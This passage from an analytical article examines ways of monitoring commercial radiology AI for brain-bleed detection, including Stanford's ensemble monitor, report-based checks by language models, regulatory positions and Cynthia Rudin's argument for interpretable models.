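The study's best-known result, a 38% improvement in accuracy, comes from the third row. Where bleeds are rare, more than half of the product's "bleed" answers are wrong. Correcting the red ones would raise the share that are right from about 46% to 63%, a relative gain of 38%. This gain comes from images that don't contain a hemorrhage, though Stanford Medicine describes it as a gain for images that do. These corrections would save radiologists from investigating bleeds that aren't there, but would not find any that the product had missed.

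The last three rows are about finding missed bleeds. Fang and colleagues conclude that the benefit outweighs the false alarms only when 30% of scans show a bleed. They compare the relative gain in accuracy with the false-alarm rate, which treats a percentage point of each as equally important, though a radiologist might not. In the last row, the monitor finds 40 missed bleeds and causes 140 needless reviews, or three and a half for each bleed. That could be worthwhile if the radiologist would otherwise have relied on the product, but the monitor adds little if the radiologist reads every scan carefully anyway.

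When Stanford counted 8,935 of its own scans in 2024, bleeds appeared in 34.8% of scans from inpatients, 9.1% from outpatients and 6.5% from the emergency department. By those counts, the monitor's most favorable results for missed bleeds apply to inpatients, and an emergency department should expect results close to the last row, although Stanford Medicine and Carey both associate the 30% figure with emergency care. A hospital would have to measure its own rate of bleeds before choosing thresholds.

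### No radiologists, no patients and unknown training data

No radiologist used the monitor in this study. Fang and colleagues calculated the accuracy gains by assuming that a radiologist would correctly reread every scan marked red. They did not measure whether radiologists worked faster, made fewer errors or ignored the warnings, nor did they track patient outcomes. Their claim that the monitor could reduce radiologists' mental workload is therefore untested.

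Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* describes a study of a commercial bleed detector in ordinary use at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, covering nearly 10,000 scans in 2021. Radiologists detected bleeds less accurately with the detector than without it, and took longer to report the scans that showed one. They had no monitor, so a confidence level might have helped them. But a high confidence level could also make automation bias worse, because a radiologist who sees that the detector and all five models agree may look less carefully.

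The product's maker keeps its training data secret, so the extent of any overlap with the five networks' training data is unknown. An overlap would make the networks and the product more likely to make the same errors. The RSNA's license allows only academic and other noncommercial use, which makes an overlap less likely but does not rule it out.

Fang and colleagues could control the overlap in a second test, on an open-source program that had come second in the RSNA competition. They retrained it on half of the competition's scans and trained the five networks on the other half. The results were similar to those for the commercial product. But the two halves came from the same collection, so a type of bleed that was rare or badly labeled in one half was probably rare or badly labeled in the other.

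The thresholds may also make the results look a little too good. Fang and colleagues chose them after seeing how accurate the product was at each level of agreement, apparently on the same scans they then used to evaluate the monitor, an advantage a new hospital would not have. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a policy brief by Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), adds that performance differed by patients' sex, age and race, probably because the training data did not represent all groups well.

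### Monitoring without labeled scans

The five networks don't need correct answers while running, but training them took thousands of labeled scans, and a hospital would need a new set for each disease. A later method from the same laboratory avoids much of that labeling. According to Carey's *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures*, Camila Gonzalez and colleagues trained a model on the hospital's own scans and radiologists' reports on them. The model turns each scan into a list of numbers and measures how far that list is from the lists for scans on which the product correctly found no bleed. A scan unusually far from these may contain a bleed the product missed.

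On a test set with 567 bleeds, the commercial product missed 206, a sensitivity of 64%. The monitor raised sensitivity to 75%, or to 81% with a more sensitive threshold, which would leave about 110 bleeds missed. The team chose the thresholds on separate data, so the doubt about the earlier result doesn't apply here. But false positives also rose "moderately", and without the exact number it is hard to say whether catching more bleeds justified the extra false alarms.

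Another approach is to have a language model compare the radiologist's report with the product's answer. Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, did this for 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals, using nine language models. They chose reports because they considered a panel of image models like Stanford's too expensive. The method works only after the radiologist has written the report, so it can reveal a decline in the product's performance but cannot warn radiologists about the scan they are reading.

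Reports are also an imperfect answer key:

- When two radiologists reviewed 1,726 of the reports, mostly ones where the language models and the product disagreed, they found 236 too ambiguous or incomplete to classify.
- The language models often mistook a swelling on the scalp for a bleed inside the skull.
- The radiologists who wrote the reports had seen the product's answers, so if the product misled one of them, the report would agree with it and the error would not show up.

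When a disease is rare, even a small rate of labeling errors can distort the result. Chavoshi and colleagues also took their labels from reports, and in a test on 100 cases, their language model wrongly found a bleed in 3% of the reports without one. At that rate, it would have mislabeled about 1,350 of the roughly 45,000 scans without a bleed, and many of these would have counted as misses by the product. The real rate was probably lower, but some of the product's 580 misses may be labeling errors.

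Monitoring can also work without reports. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a system that checks two commercial chest X-ray products at two British hospital trusts for unusual images, changes in how often a product reports each finding, and changes in how often human readers accept the product's answers. The second signal would reveal a product that suddenly reported twice as many collapsed lungs, but not one that missed ten more and wrongly reported ten more, because the total would stay the same.

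On the third signal, readers at one trust accepted the product's answers more and more often over ten sessions in three months, while acceptance at the other stayed level. Luis and colleagues interpret the rise as growing automation bias. It could also mean that the readers had learned where the product was right, and the study did not compare their decisions with a correct diagnosis. The work was a simulation on old X-rays, led by the company that sells the platform. The platform deleted its raw data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted the second trust's data, so they could report the first two signals for only one trust.

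Neither the Stanford study nor the 2026 policy brief names a hospital that routinely uses the five-network monitor. The nearest equivalent for a commercial bleed detector is the RADAR prototype by Flanders and colleagues. Over nine months, it compared the detector's results with reports on more than 16,000 scans from 18 hospitals.

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Mayo Clinic built itself and uses to routinely monitor 17 AI programs. Staff track how often each program runs, how often it crashes and whether the images have changed. In one case, a program's weekly run count fell to zero because someone had changed the description attached to a type of MRI scan, and the software had stopped sending those scans to the program. Tracking run counts doesn't measure whether a program's answers are right, but it catches a failure that five extra networks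 could miss. If a bleed detector stops receiving scans, it raises no alerts, and a radiologist could assume that there are no bleeds.

### Who should do the monitoring

American regulators have not settled this. In a *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA wrote that tests on past data are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments" and asked how hospitals and companies measure performance in use, but it proposed no rules. In April 2026, the agency refused to exempt certain radiology programs, including ones that flag urgent scans, from review before sale. Its reasons included the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

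In Britain, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), a guide from the Royal College of Radiologists, assigns much of the monitoring to hospital departments. It tells them to compare the AI's answers with a reference standard, ideally a laboratory result or the patient's eventual outcome, and to track how often the AI and radiologists disagree.

Fang and colleagues argue in their policy brief that hospitals cannot do this alone. They want regulators to consider requiring vendors to make monitoring possible, with an independent body such as the American College of Radiology overseeing it. Independence matters because a vendor may lose sales by reporting a fault in its own product. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that the nonprofit ECRI said in November 2026 it would work with the FDA on tracking AI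 devices and was looking for hospitals to take part. Monitoring is of little use unless someone has the authority to act on it, and ECRI's Marcus Schabacker also urged buyers to decide how they would detect a failure and who could take a device offline.

All of this becomes harder if hospitals let AI report normal scans without a radiologist. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that hospitals could then no longer use the usual audits, which compare one reader's report with another's. It suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the AI has called normal.

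### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people should avoid this situation in the first place. In the 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs as well. Designers restrict an interpretable model's calculation so that people can follow how the model reaches each answer.

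Rudin's best-known example comes from criminal justice. Some American courts use a secret commercial formula to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. A few rules based on age, sex and number of previous offenses were about as accurate on data from Florida. Rudin thinks simple models can often match complex ones like this. When many models fit the data almost equally well, at least one is likely to be simple, but developers rarely look for it.

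The argument is a good objection to the Stanford monitor, because it uses five black boxes to supervise another. A radiologist who sees that two of the five networks agree with the product doesn't learn which part of the scan the models disagree about or why, and can only read the scan again.

The usual reply is that images are different. A short rule can use the columns in a table of defendants because each one means something, but a single pixel in a brain scan means almost nothing, and nobody has managed to write rules that turn millions of pixels into a reliable diagnosis. Rudin's essay addresses this objection with an image classifier that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures. The classifier adds up the similarity scores to reach its answer, and it can display the matching parts, such as the bird's head next to the head of a known sparrow.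 But it calculates similarity from learned features that are hard to inspect, so two patches with a high score may not look alike to a person.

In a 2024 study, Rudin and colleagues compared Mirai, a black box that predicts breast cancer from mammograms, with AsymMirai, a simplified version that bases its prediction on local differences between the left and right breast and can show where they are. For cancer within one year, AsymMirai had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.84 for Mirai. For cancer within five years, the scores were 0.66 and 0.71. AsymMirai was therefore much easier to understand and kept most of Mirai's performance. However, the study doesn't establish how much performance an interpretable model would lose on brain scans, and AsymMirai still uses a neural network to extract the features it compares.

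Interpretability would also help more with false alarms than with missed bleeds. If a program reports a bleed and shows the spot and the reason, a radiologist can check it in seconds. If it reports no bleed, there is no spot to show, and the radiologist has to search the whole scan. The product Stanford tested missed bleeds 532 times and raised only 60 false alarms.

Recent results support Rudin's warning about black boxes that explain themselves. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested five models that answer questions about chest X-rays. Two of them missed the collapsed lung in all 432 X-rays that showed one, yet still wrote fluent explanations that listed the signs of a collapsed lung as absent. A doctor who judged the models by their explanations would have had no reason to doubt them.

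The same experiment also supports checking one model with another. A third model detected 67% of those collapsed lungs, so an alarm triggered when the models disagreed would have exposed that share of the errors. The benefit would also depend on how many false alarms the third model raised.

Hospitals can combine the two approaches. An interpretable model still needs monitoring, because it can also get worse when a hospital buys a new scanner. A hospital that already has a black box can start supervising it without waiting for a replacement. A hospital that is still choosing a model can ask vendors to test an interpretable one on the same scans, to find out how much accuracy, if any, the hospital would give up by using it.
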